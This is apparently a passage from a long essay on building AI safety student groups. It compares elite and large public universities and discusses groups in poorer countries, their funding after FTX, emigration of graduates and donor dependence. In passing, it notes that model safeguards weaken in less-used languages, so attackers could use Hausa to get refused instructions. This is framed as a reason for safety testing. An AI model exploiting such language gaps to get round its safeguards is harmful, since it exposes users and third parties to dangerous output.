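Here "share interested" means the proportion of students who would join if the club reached them. The eight large universities have about 4.6 times as many students as the Ivy League universities (287,000 ÷ 63,000). If clubs reach the same share of students everywhere, interest must therefore be about 4.6 times as common at the Ivy League universities for the two sets of clubs to be the same size. Marcel's guesses range from five times, which would give the Ivy League clubs about 10% more members, to 20 times, which would give them more than four times as many.

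The answer is very different if each club can reach only a fixed number of students, for example because it has one organiser and one stall. The size of the university then no longer matters, and the elite campus is the better choice if its students are even slightly more interested.

The table shows both cases for an average university from each of Lemien's two sets. All the inputs except the student numbers are invented for illustration. In this example, 1% of the students reached at the large university join, and each club reaches either 10% of students or 1,000 students.

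| Interest at the elite university, compared with the large one | Elite, 10% reached | Large, 10% reached | Elite, 1,000 reached | Large, 1,000 reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 24 members | 36 members | 30 members | 10 members |
| 5 times | 39 members | 36 members | 50 members | 10 members |
| 20 times | 158 members | 36 members | 200 members | 10 members |

Real clubs are probably somewhere in between. A departmental newsletter reaches everyone on its list, however long, while dinners and individual conversations take an organiser's time for each person. If a campus four times as large lets a club reach twice as many people, the break-even point falls from 4.6 to about 2.1.

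The calculation also counts all members equally, which people who think impact varies greatly between individuals would reject. If the average member at an elite university later achieves twice as much as the average member elsewhere, the break-even point under equal reach halves to 2.3. Nobody has measured that difference for AI safety groups, so the multiplier a supporter chooses mostly reflects what they already believe.

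Marcel's range may be too high for Lemien's comparison, because it describes the gap between the Ivy League and middle-ranking universities. The gap between Princeton and Wisconsin is presumably smaller, and it may be even smaller for AI safety, since large public universities often have very strong computing departments.

### Where the next organiser adds most

Harvard already has a club, so a supporter usually has to choose between giving that club more help and starting one at Ohio State.

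Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first organiser at an elite campus recruits five times as many people as the first at a large public one, and that each further organiser on the same campus adds half as many as the one before. The first three organisers would recruit more people at the elite campus, but the fourth would recruit more at the public one. Even if the elite campus started with a twentyfold advantage, the sixth organiser would recruit more people at the public one. Harvard and MIT had more than a dozen organisers between them in 2022.

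The real decline may be slower. A second organiser can be worth more than the first, because a lone founder tends to burn out or graduate, and later organisers may run research projects instead of recruiting. But a rough comparison suggests organisers on less famous campuses can do about as well. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT course received about 18 applications per organiser. UBC's new group, with four organisers, received about 15 per organiser in its first term. These are only two cases from different years, and the Harvard and MIT organisers also ran an office and retreats.

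Outside help probably also makes more difference to a new club. In a CEA survey, organisers of newer clubs at its focus universities rated its support 4.8 out of 7, higher than organisers of more established clubs had. Organisers in CEA's programme for starting clubs, which was not limited to focus universities, rated it 9.1 out of 10. High ratings do not show that the clubs achieved more, but a founder who has never planned a term has more to learn from a mentor than someone running a large club at Oxford.

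Student organisers also cannot move between universities. CEA could send a Campus Specialist to a university they had never attended, but a second-year student at Ohio State can only run a club there, so supporting that student does not take an organiser away from Harvard. The support takes a few hours of a mentor's time and some dinners, so a willing and capable founder is worth backing almost anywhere. Searching for founders takes more resources, so it makes sense to rank campuses for the search, as the AI Safety Seeding Initiative does with its list of priority schools.

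### Where the most able students study

Aaron Bergman, a Georgetown graduate whom five top universities had rejected, argued in 2022 that most students able enough for the Ivy League study elsewhere. He looked at four years of applications from students at his old high school who scored in about the top 0.5% on the SAT or ACT, the American admissions tests. Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT and Stanford each accepted at most 24% of these applicants. Bergman guessed that about 35% would get into at least one if they applied to all five.

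He then compared published scores and found that at around 50 universities, at least a quarter of students had scored as well as the median student at Harvard or Princeton. Harvard's 25th-percentile score is about the same as the 75th-percentile score at the University of Maryland, which accepts nearly half of its applicants.

The admissions data came from one public school in a wealthy area, and at least one score in Bergman's charts looks wrong. A reader noticed that the charts appeared to show the University of Pennsylvania's much higher results for Penn State. The general pattern is still plausible, because a few small universities don't have room for everyone with a very high score.

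One reader objected that Bergman had set the threshold for talent too low. Of about 40 people the reader knew who had attended olympiad training camps or been finalists in research contests, all but one or two had gone to top-ten universities. High SAT scores are too common to identify exceptional talent, and the most talented people may be much more concentrated at top universities. But the reader's acquaintances are not a random sample, because someone at a top university is likely to know others who went to one.

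Other readers checked where extremely successful people had studied. Of 32 recent winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, six had been undergraduates at a top-ten American university, 16 at other American universities and ten outside the United States. Of 97 founders of start-ups worth at least $10 billion, 19 had attended a top-ten American university. Of 22 recent winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, only one had been an undergraduate in the United States, at Harvard.

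Most of these people studied outside the top ten, which supports Bergman. But top-ten universities teach so few students that future winners were still far more common there. Using Noahpinion's enrolment figures as a rough guide, a student at a top university was about 80 times as likely to win a Turing Award as an American student elsewhere. (The winners studied decades ago, and the comparison group includes every small local college, so the gap with a university like Wisconsin would be much smaller.)

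Bergman and his critics are therefore often talking about different things. He is right about the number of able students, and they are right about how concentrated those students are. For example, about three-quarters of Harvard students reach a score that only a quarter of Maryland students do, but a university with Maryland's scores and six times Harvard's enrolment would have twice as many such students as Harvard.

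The share of able students on a campus matters most when an organiser has to talk to people one at a time, and their total number matters more when students find the club themselves. Honours colleges at public universities offer some of both because they admit the universities' strongest applicants. According to one reader, Penn State's honours college has test scores similar to Princeton's and about half as many undergraduates. An organiser could send a notice to the honours college first. Supporters can also pay for online courses, which can accept able students from anywhere, so they don't have to choose between campuses.

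It is less clear how well a university's name predicts good work. A manager at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had helped screen up to 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs and saw no link between an elite education and doing well on the organisation's tests. When a colleague doubted this, the manager checked where staff had studied. Thirteen of 41 research and executive staff (32%) had attended a top-25 university, as had five of the 12 who managed people. In a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, 22% of those who named their university had attended one in the top 20. The manager conceded that the staff count might undercut the original claim. Without knowing where the applicants had studied, nobody can tell whether candidates from elite universities did better or applied more often.

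### What surveys of successful people can show

Supporters of concentrating on top universities often cite *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), a survey of 217 people whom Open Philanthropy expected to have unusually valuable careers. Respondents named local groups among their biggest influences more often than anything else, and most of that influence came from university groups. The student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of all the impact that respondents credited to groups of any kind.

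Those four clubs clearly mattered to many of the people in the survey, but that doesn't mean another dollar or organiser would do more good there than elsewhere. The four were among the oldest and best-supported clubs, and may have had a large share of all club members. If they had half of all members, one would expect them to have half of the impact even if they were only of average quality.

Open Philanthropy also selected people it already knew about and thought promising. It was more likely to notice someone who had passed through a well-known club than an equally good researcher from a state university. Students who never heard of the field because their university had no club could not appear in the survey. The 2023 career survey that Chin and Rodskog cite has the same gap, so it cannot show whether a new group at Ohio State would do as well as the old ones.

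People also can't easily tell what a club did for them. One former organiser, replying to CEA's *A huge opportunity for impact*, said that running a group had hardly contributed to his later career, and that enthusiasm for the ideas had led to both.

A better test would be to follow everyone who joined a club at several kinds of university and compare them with similar students who had no club. An easier test would use the years when Stanford's club was dormant. If the club was as important as the surveys suggest, fewer students from those years should have gone on to work on these problems. CEA assumed that the movement had lost several future leaders because of the lapse, but does not appear to have checked.

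### Elitism, diversity and public trust

Some objections to concentrating on top universities would apply even if doing so produced more researchers. People recruited from the same 10 or 20 universities tend to have similar backgrounds and may miss the same mistakes. One reader of *On Elitism in EA* also objected that a movement recruited this way leaves decisions about how to help the world to the people who least need help.

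Adding campuses may broaden the range of opinion less than expected. A new club at a public university will probably use the same reading list as Harvard's, and its keenest members will apply to the same few programmes. The club would still bring in people with different experience, who might notice different problems in the readings, but this would help only if others listened to them when they disagreed.

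Elite universities select partly for wealth. Another reader cited a student newspaper's finding that 20% of Oxford students have jobs, compared with 57% nationally, and argued that many people cannot afford to study there without family help or savings. *On Elitism in EA* treats financial security as an advantage because it makes an uncertain career easier to pursue. A supporter could pay people who lack that security, but Pathfinder does not pay undergraduates, and unpaid organising is easiest for students who don't need a job. This probably makes it harder to start clubs on poorer campuses.

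CEA's list also favoured English-speaking countries, and it included no university in continental Europe, Canada or Australia. One reader pointed out that French and German students find it much harder to get to Oxford or Harvard than British and American students do, so the list effectively set a higher standard for them. Other readers replied that Germany and Australia have less of a hierarchy among universities, which spreads promising students out and gives a recruiter no obvious place to start. Although this makes those countries harder to cover, it isn't a reason to give their students less weight.

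Public trust may matter more for AI safety than for most causes, because many of its proposals need new laws. A 2023 Washington Post article on the early clubs had a headline about elite schools fixated on an AI apocalypse. Groups at Purdue or George Mason make it harder to dismiss the subject as a hobby for privileged students. The effect on public trust is probably small, though, since few voters know which student clubs exist.

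The current head of CEA's university team, Joris, has written that it is sad that so few people have so much influence. He still thinks it is right to recruit them, because they have that influence whether or not anyone asks them to use it well. His argument justifies having good clubs at Oxford and Harvard, but it doesn't show how many organisers those clubs need before the next organiser should go elsewhere.

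### If there is little time

Organisers who expect powerful AI soon, and therefore prioritise graduate students, have a reason to favour universities with many doctoral students in machine learning. A new club may take a year to become established, and its first-year members will not graduate for several more. When CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme, it similarly warned that recruiting students might not be worthwhile for someone who expected decisive developments within five to ten years, though it thought it could be on a timescale of 15 to 20.

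But having little time also weakens CEA's original reason for choosing elite universities. People usually take decades to become senators, Nobel laureates or major philanthropists. Someone who expects the important decisions to come by 2030 should care less about who will be powerful in 2050 and more about who can already run experiments or draft regulations. That could make Georgia Tech and Purdue higher priorities than Swarthmore and Yale.

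Kairos estimates that its most promising participants start useful work within five to nine months, which makes the delay less of a problem. If this holds for students outside the best-known universities, members of a club that opens at Ohio State this year could be doing useful work by the end of next year. Kairos has not published separate figures for different kinds of university.

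## Arguments over building groups where no AI safety field exists

Students who start a group in a country with no AI safety researchers are also introducing the subject there, and if they do it badly they could put off professors and officials for years. Renan Araujo raised this worry in June 2023 in *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC*, part of the *EA Strategy Fortnight* series on the future of effective altruism. Araujo used LMIC (low- and middle-income countries) to mean developing countries with practically no AI safety community. Buenos Aires and Cape Town have since developed AI safety communities.

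Araujo's post is a quick draft based mainly on working on Condor Camp, the residential programme for Brazilian students, and talking to dozens of organisers in other poorer countries.

### Before and after the FTX collapse

Araujo divided the recent history of this work into three phases. In the growth phase, which lasted until November 2022, organisers could easily get money for experiments, including many projects in poorer countries. Organisers often introduced AI safety through arguments about future generations, which were hard to make where poverty and disease were obviously more urgent. But the stakes seemed low, and a new project could at least find talented students and show whether the idea worked.

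The crisis phase began when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable Future Fund could no longer pay many of the grants it had promised. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* reports that an Indian foundation with one of these grants, for teaching gifted children online, learned the news from an effective altruism forum. Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new grants for work on long-term risks until it set a new standard for them.

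Araujo thought the loss of money hit organisers in poorer countries harder because more of them helped pay their families' bills. Many also felt they would get few chances at a good career and could not risk months without income. By the time money arrived, some had already taken other work or did not want to go through the same uncertainty again.

The scandal also damaged the groups' reputation. Fortune (2022) reported that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been close to the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment in the movement became public at about the same time. Araujo heard that professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico were telling newcomers, including Condor Camp participants, that AI safety work resembled a doomsday cult. Unlike students at Oxford, most of these students had no local researcher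 to ask for a second opinion.

The third phase began in March 2023. ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject, and a widely publicised open letter that month called for a pause in training the most powerful models. People became much more willing to discuss extreme risks, and funders returned, though they expected more of applicants.

Later events mostly fit this account. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Condor Camp in June 2023, students in Rio founded their group in July, and the IIT Delhi course was due to start in August. But FTX was not the only cause of the earlier trouble. According to a 2023 write-up on the Spanish-speaking effective altruism community, activity in its online workspace stopped growing in early February, when its full-time coordinator resigned after an internal dispute.

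Chilean students also launched their AI safety group that February, during the crisis. A cheap campus event like their opening hackathon can go ahead after a loss of grants that would close a project with salaries to pay. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that closed in richer and poorer countries, so the only evidence that poorer countries suffered more is Araujo's judgement.

### Whether a weak group can do harm

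By mid-2023 Araujo worried more about amateurish work than about scandal. Many other groups were trying to influence AI policy, so an official who had one frustrating meeting with AI safety organisers could easily turn to another group.

The later evidence is fairly reassuring. Universities in Buenos Aires and Cape Town have hosted research fellowships, and the head of Nigeria's information technology agency spoke at AI Safety Nigeria's summit. The closest case to the outcome Araujo feared is the Rio group's loss of university support, which its organisers attribute to poor communication among staff. Less visible failures, such as a professor attending one bad talk and ignoring every later invitation, would not appear in public records.

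*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written in 2026 by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accepts that capacity-building projects can misrepresent ideas and alienate potential supporters. The grantmaker believes the benefits have far outweighed these harms, but gives no separate evidence for poorer countries.

Araujo also worried that training would supply AI companies with staff to make their systems more capable. Araujo had met people from poorer countries who accepted the arguments for AI safety, went abroad on fellowships and ended up doing such work. Governments, too, might only be interested in catching up if they see AI safety the way Brazilian presidents of both left and right have described environmental protection, as a luxury for rich countries.

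The most relevant figures come from MATS, a selective research training programme. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 (46%) replied. Only one (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities. Two others who did such work replied too late to be counted, which suggests that people who did not reply on time may have been more likely to do it. MATS also selects people who already want to do safety research, whereas a beginners' course in Lagos or Kathmandu attracts many students who simply like AI. No group in a poorer country seems to have published how many of its members later joined AI companies.

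A few more engineers would hardly change the speed of such a large industry, but a founder could matter much more. Readers replying to the Coefficient Giving grantmaker argued over whether earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics said that if they had, those efforts might have done more harm than good. Defenders replied that the same efforts had produced most of the people working on catastrophic risks. A survey of 72 people provides little evidence about the chance that one of them will start a leading AI company.

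A third possibility is that groups achieve little because the strongest students would find foreign programmes anyway. Some clearly do, since in autumn 2025 the remote research programme SPAR had participants in at least 44 countries where Pathfinder supported no campus organiser, though some of those countries had other local groups. But most survey respondents at the Chilean hackathon had never heard of AI safety, so they could not have been looking for a programme in it.

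The organisers of the Bogotá hackathon, which turned away most of its applicants, could help settle this by tracking whether the people they accepted were any more likely to enter the field than those who narrowly missed a place.

### Starting with a small course

Araujo advised new organisers to begin by teaching a small group of colleagues or students, without much advertising, and to ask experienced people for criticism before putting months into a plan. Araujo recommended approaching senior officials only after some success and good feedback, and thought newcomers who began by trying to influence regional policy were usually making a mistake.

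BAISH, the Buenos Aires group, ran several small courses before it expanded. AI Safety Nigeria moved faster, teaching officials and holding a national summit while its university reading groups were still new. Neither approach has led to obvious public trouble, so these two cases don't show that caution was necessary.

Araujo also had doubts about the advice. Moving quickly while the public is interested might be better, because the first groups to arrive could set the terms of the debate. The whole effort might also be harmful if it mainly speeds up AI development. Poorer countries also differ too much for one rule to suit them all. Student groups, however, would lose little by following the advice, since most would begin with a small course anyway.

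### Three approaches and what each would teach

The Brazilian researcher who surveyed Latin American AI safety work in 2026 described three ways to relate to the existing field. People can "fit in" by joining institutions in richer countries, "build parallel" by creating separate national capacity, or "reshape" foreign methods to suit local problems. The researcher prefers reshaping and compares it to *antropofagia* (cultural cannibalism), the 1920s Brazilian modernists' idea of absorbing foreign influences to make something new.

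The survey covers the whole field, but each posture suggests a different kind of student group:

| Approach | What members would learn | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Fit in | The standard reading list, machine learning, and how to apply to programmes abroad | Places on programmes such as SPAR, then research jobs |
| Build parallel | How to train and run models, collect local data and write national policy | Models, computing centres and expert staff within the country |
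| Reshape | How to test models in local languages and against local threats | Faults that developers fix, and tests that other researchers use |

Most existing groups mainly help their members fit into the AI safety field elsewhere. BAISH counts the places its members get on outside programmes, and AI Safety Hub Nigeria has built its beginners' course around choosing and applying for such programmes. These places are easy to count, but they don't show whether anyone in the groups' own countries has become better able to deal with AI.

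The region's clearest attempt to build parallel capacity is LatamGPT, an open language model coordinated by the Chilean centre CENIA. It uses text from the region in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages. The researcher found no systematic safety tests of the model. Students who learned to build such models might help speakers of those languages. But their group would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary AI club, and it could add to the problem of training people for AI development.

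National capacity can also improve policy. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. They might host the data centres where companies train dangerous models, or employ the people who rate models' answers during training. Local developers might also make a freely available model more dangerous by training it further. Poorer countries have influenced international rules before, for example by arguing that public health should come before patent rights.

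A law student in Delhi might therefore study the regulation of data centres or how countries negotiate treaties. The argument is less useful to a group in Zambia or Nepal, which have less computing power and diplomatic influence than India, although those countries could still act through a coalition.

Reshaping is probably the easiest of the three for students to try with few resources. One example is the Federal University of Goiás's test, in Brazil, of harmful requests about minority groups. In that test, how readily a model refused could change sharply with the group named. The 2026 survey found no similar test of the same size in Spanish, and no test for hate speech or jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its own rules) in any Indigenous language.

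Students can write and check prompts in their own language without much computing power, but they still need some research training. AI Safety México and colleagues wanted hackathon participants to work on problems relevant to Mexico, but mentors first had to steer many of them towards research. A group that wants to reshape the field would probably still begin with the standard course, then choose different projects.

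Such projects may now find partners more easily. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) summarises the launch at the New Delhi AI summit of a network for safety organisations in poorer countries. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, said there that AI was spreading quickly into critical services in places where institutions had little capacity to manage it.

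### Whether graduates should leave

Members who want to work on AI safety full time often have to go abroad. Replying to the 2026 survey, a reader who had looked at careers for young people in Chile wrote that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union. The reader thought that people who strongly prefer local work usually have no good argument for it. Araujo left and now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

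Emigration makes it harder to keep a local group going. It leaves few experts nearby to mentor members, as Gelves found in Bogotá. If the best members also leave every year, the group keeps starting over with beginners.

Suppose a graduate could do three times as much useful research abroad as at home. Staying would be equally valuable if the graduate brought in two people who would not otherwise have entered the field, and who each did as much as the graduate could at home. An organiser with a good course and a room might manage this over a few years, but someone doing research alone, with no students, probably would not.

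Members who emigrate can still mentor projects or lead discussions online. Groups could ask departing members to do this, and report how many still teach or mentor a year later alongside how many found jobs.

Many students cannot emigrate because of visa restrictions or family responsibilities, so they need employers at home. Governments may provide a few. India launched an AI safety institute in January 2025, and Kenya has joined the international network of such institutes, but no Latin American government had one in operation when the survey came out. Liz Orembo, a Kenyan technology policy researcher, suggests a shared institute under the African Union because few African countries could staff their own. Without such employers, students who stay will mostly have to work on AI safety in their spare time.

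### Present harms and future catastrophes

Critics also question whether students in poorer countries should work on catastrophic risks. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) argues that AI safety discussions have focused too much on speculative existential risks and too little on the harms AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that talk of catastrophe diverts money and legitimacy from work on those harms.

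In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) accepts that concerns about advanced models are legitimate but argues that many AI harms in Africa come from how institutions use fairly ordinary systems. A credit-scoring system can shut out people who work informally, and an automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal. A model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still mistranslate medical advice. A United Nations scientific panel described machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

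A student group displaces work on present harms only if its members or supporters would otherwise have done that work. Probably few of the beginners at the Chilean hackathon, for example, would otherwise have campaigned against unfair credit scores. Open Philanthropy's grants came from a budget for catastrophic risks, and little of that money would have gone to digital rights groups instead. Student groups could more plausibly draw officials' time away from present harms, since a small ministry may have only one person working on AI.

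One reply is that both kinds of concern include a gradual loss of human control. The 2026 survey cites work by Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI makes their participation less necessary. Latin Americans have long had similar worries about depending on foreign technology. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, Oladimeji makes the related argument that weak regulators in Africa could let human oversight erode as governments adopt AI surveillance.

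This reply only partly answers the critics. A ministry may be fully in control of an automated welfare system even when people cannot appeal against its decisions. An appeals tribunal would help those people but do nothing about a model that deceives its developers. Still, officials who cannot explain or overrule the systems they have now are unlikely to manage more capable ones well.

The other reply, about language, is more useful in practice. According to the 2026 survey, most research finds that models' safeguards are much weaker in less-used languages and when people mix languages, and that fixes made in English often fail in other languages. A Hausa speaker might therefore get dangerous medical advice, and an attacker anywhere could use Hausa to get instructions that the model would refuse to give in English. Students could test for both problems with the same set of prompts.

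The work requires more than translation. Oladimeji, who builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, finds that AI trained on Western text often misunderstands how West Africans express mental distress. Usman, whose Hausa leaflet lacked words for basic AI terms, argues in *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety* that people without this vocabulary also miss out on the protection AI safety is supposed to provide.

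Covering both present and future harms can still divide a group, as it did at UBC, where members argued all year about the group's purpose. A shared project on language safeguards would let members work together without first agreeing on which harms matter most.

### Depending on American money

Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Open Philanthropy's four known grants for the Latin American programmes came to $1.42 million over several years, less than 1% of what the team gave in 2025 alone. Losing even one grant of this size can close a local programme.

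The 2026 survey argues that reliance on American donors linked to effective altruism makes local institutions wary of seeming to serve someone else's agenda. It gives no example of an institution that refused to work with a group for this reason. But there is some evidence that outsiders misjudge local organisers. In one account from the Spanish-speaking effective altruism community, an organiser wanted to do research in their field of expertise, and a grantmaker advised them to translate texts instead, then put the request on hold. The writer thought miscommunication was the more likely explanation, and a reader in Uganda pointed out that rejected grant applications are normal everywhere.

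Local funders have so far offered little alternative. National research councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico pay for AI research, but the survey found no programmes specifically for AI safety. Even LatamGPT, which is meant to reduce dependence on foreign models, gets money from Amazon's cloud business and a regional development bank.

More foreign money may be coming. A reader of the Coefficient Giving grantmaker's post expects large donations from people who got rich through Anthropic. Their donations would make groups less dependent on one foundation, but critics could then say that people enriched by an AI company were paying students to study the risks of its products.

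A group can protect some of its independence by keeping its basic course cheap. If a university provides the room and the only expense is dinner, the course can continue after a donor leaves, and organisers can turn down a grant with unwelcome conditions. Paid organisers and research fellowships are harder to protect this way. Groups that have them could at least publish who funds them and let local academics choose the research topics, since a donor in San Francisco is unlikely to know which problems matter most in Kano or Santiago.
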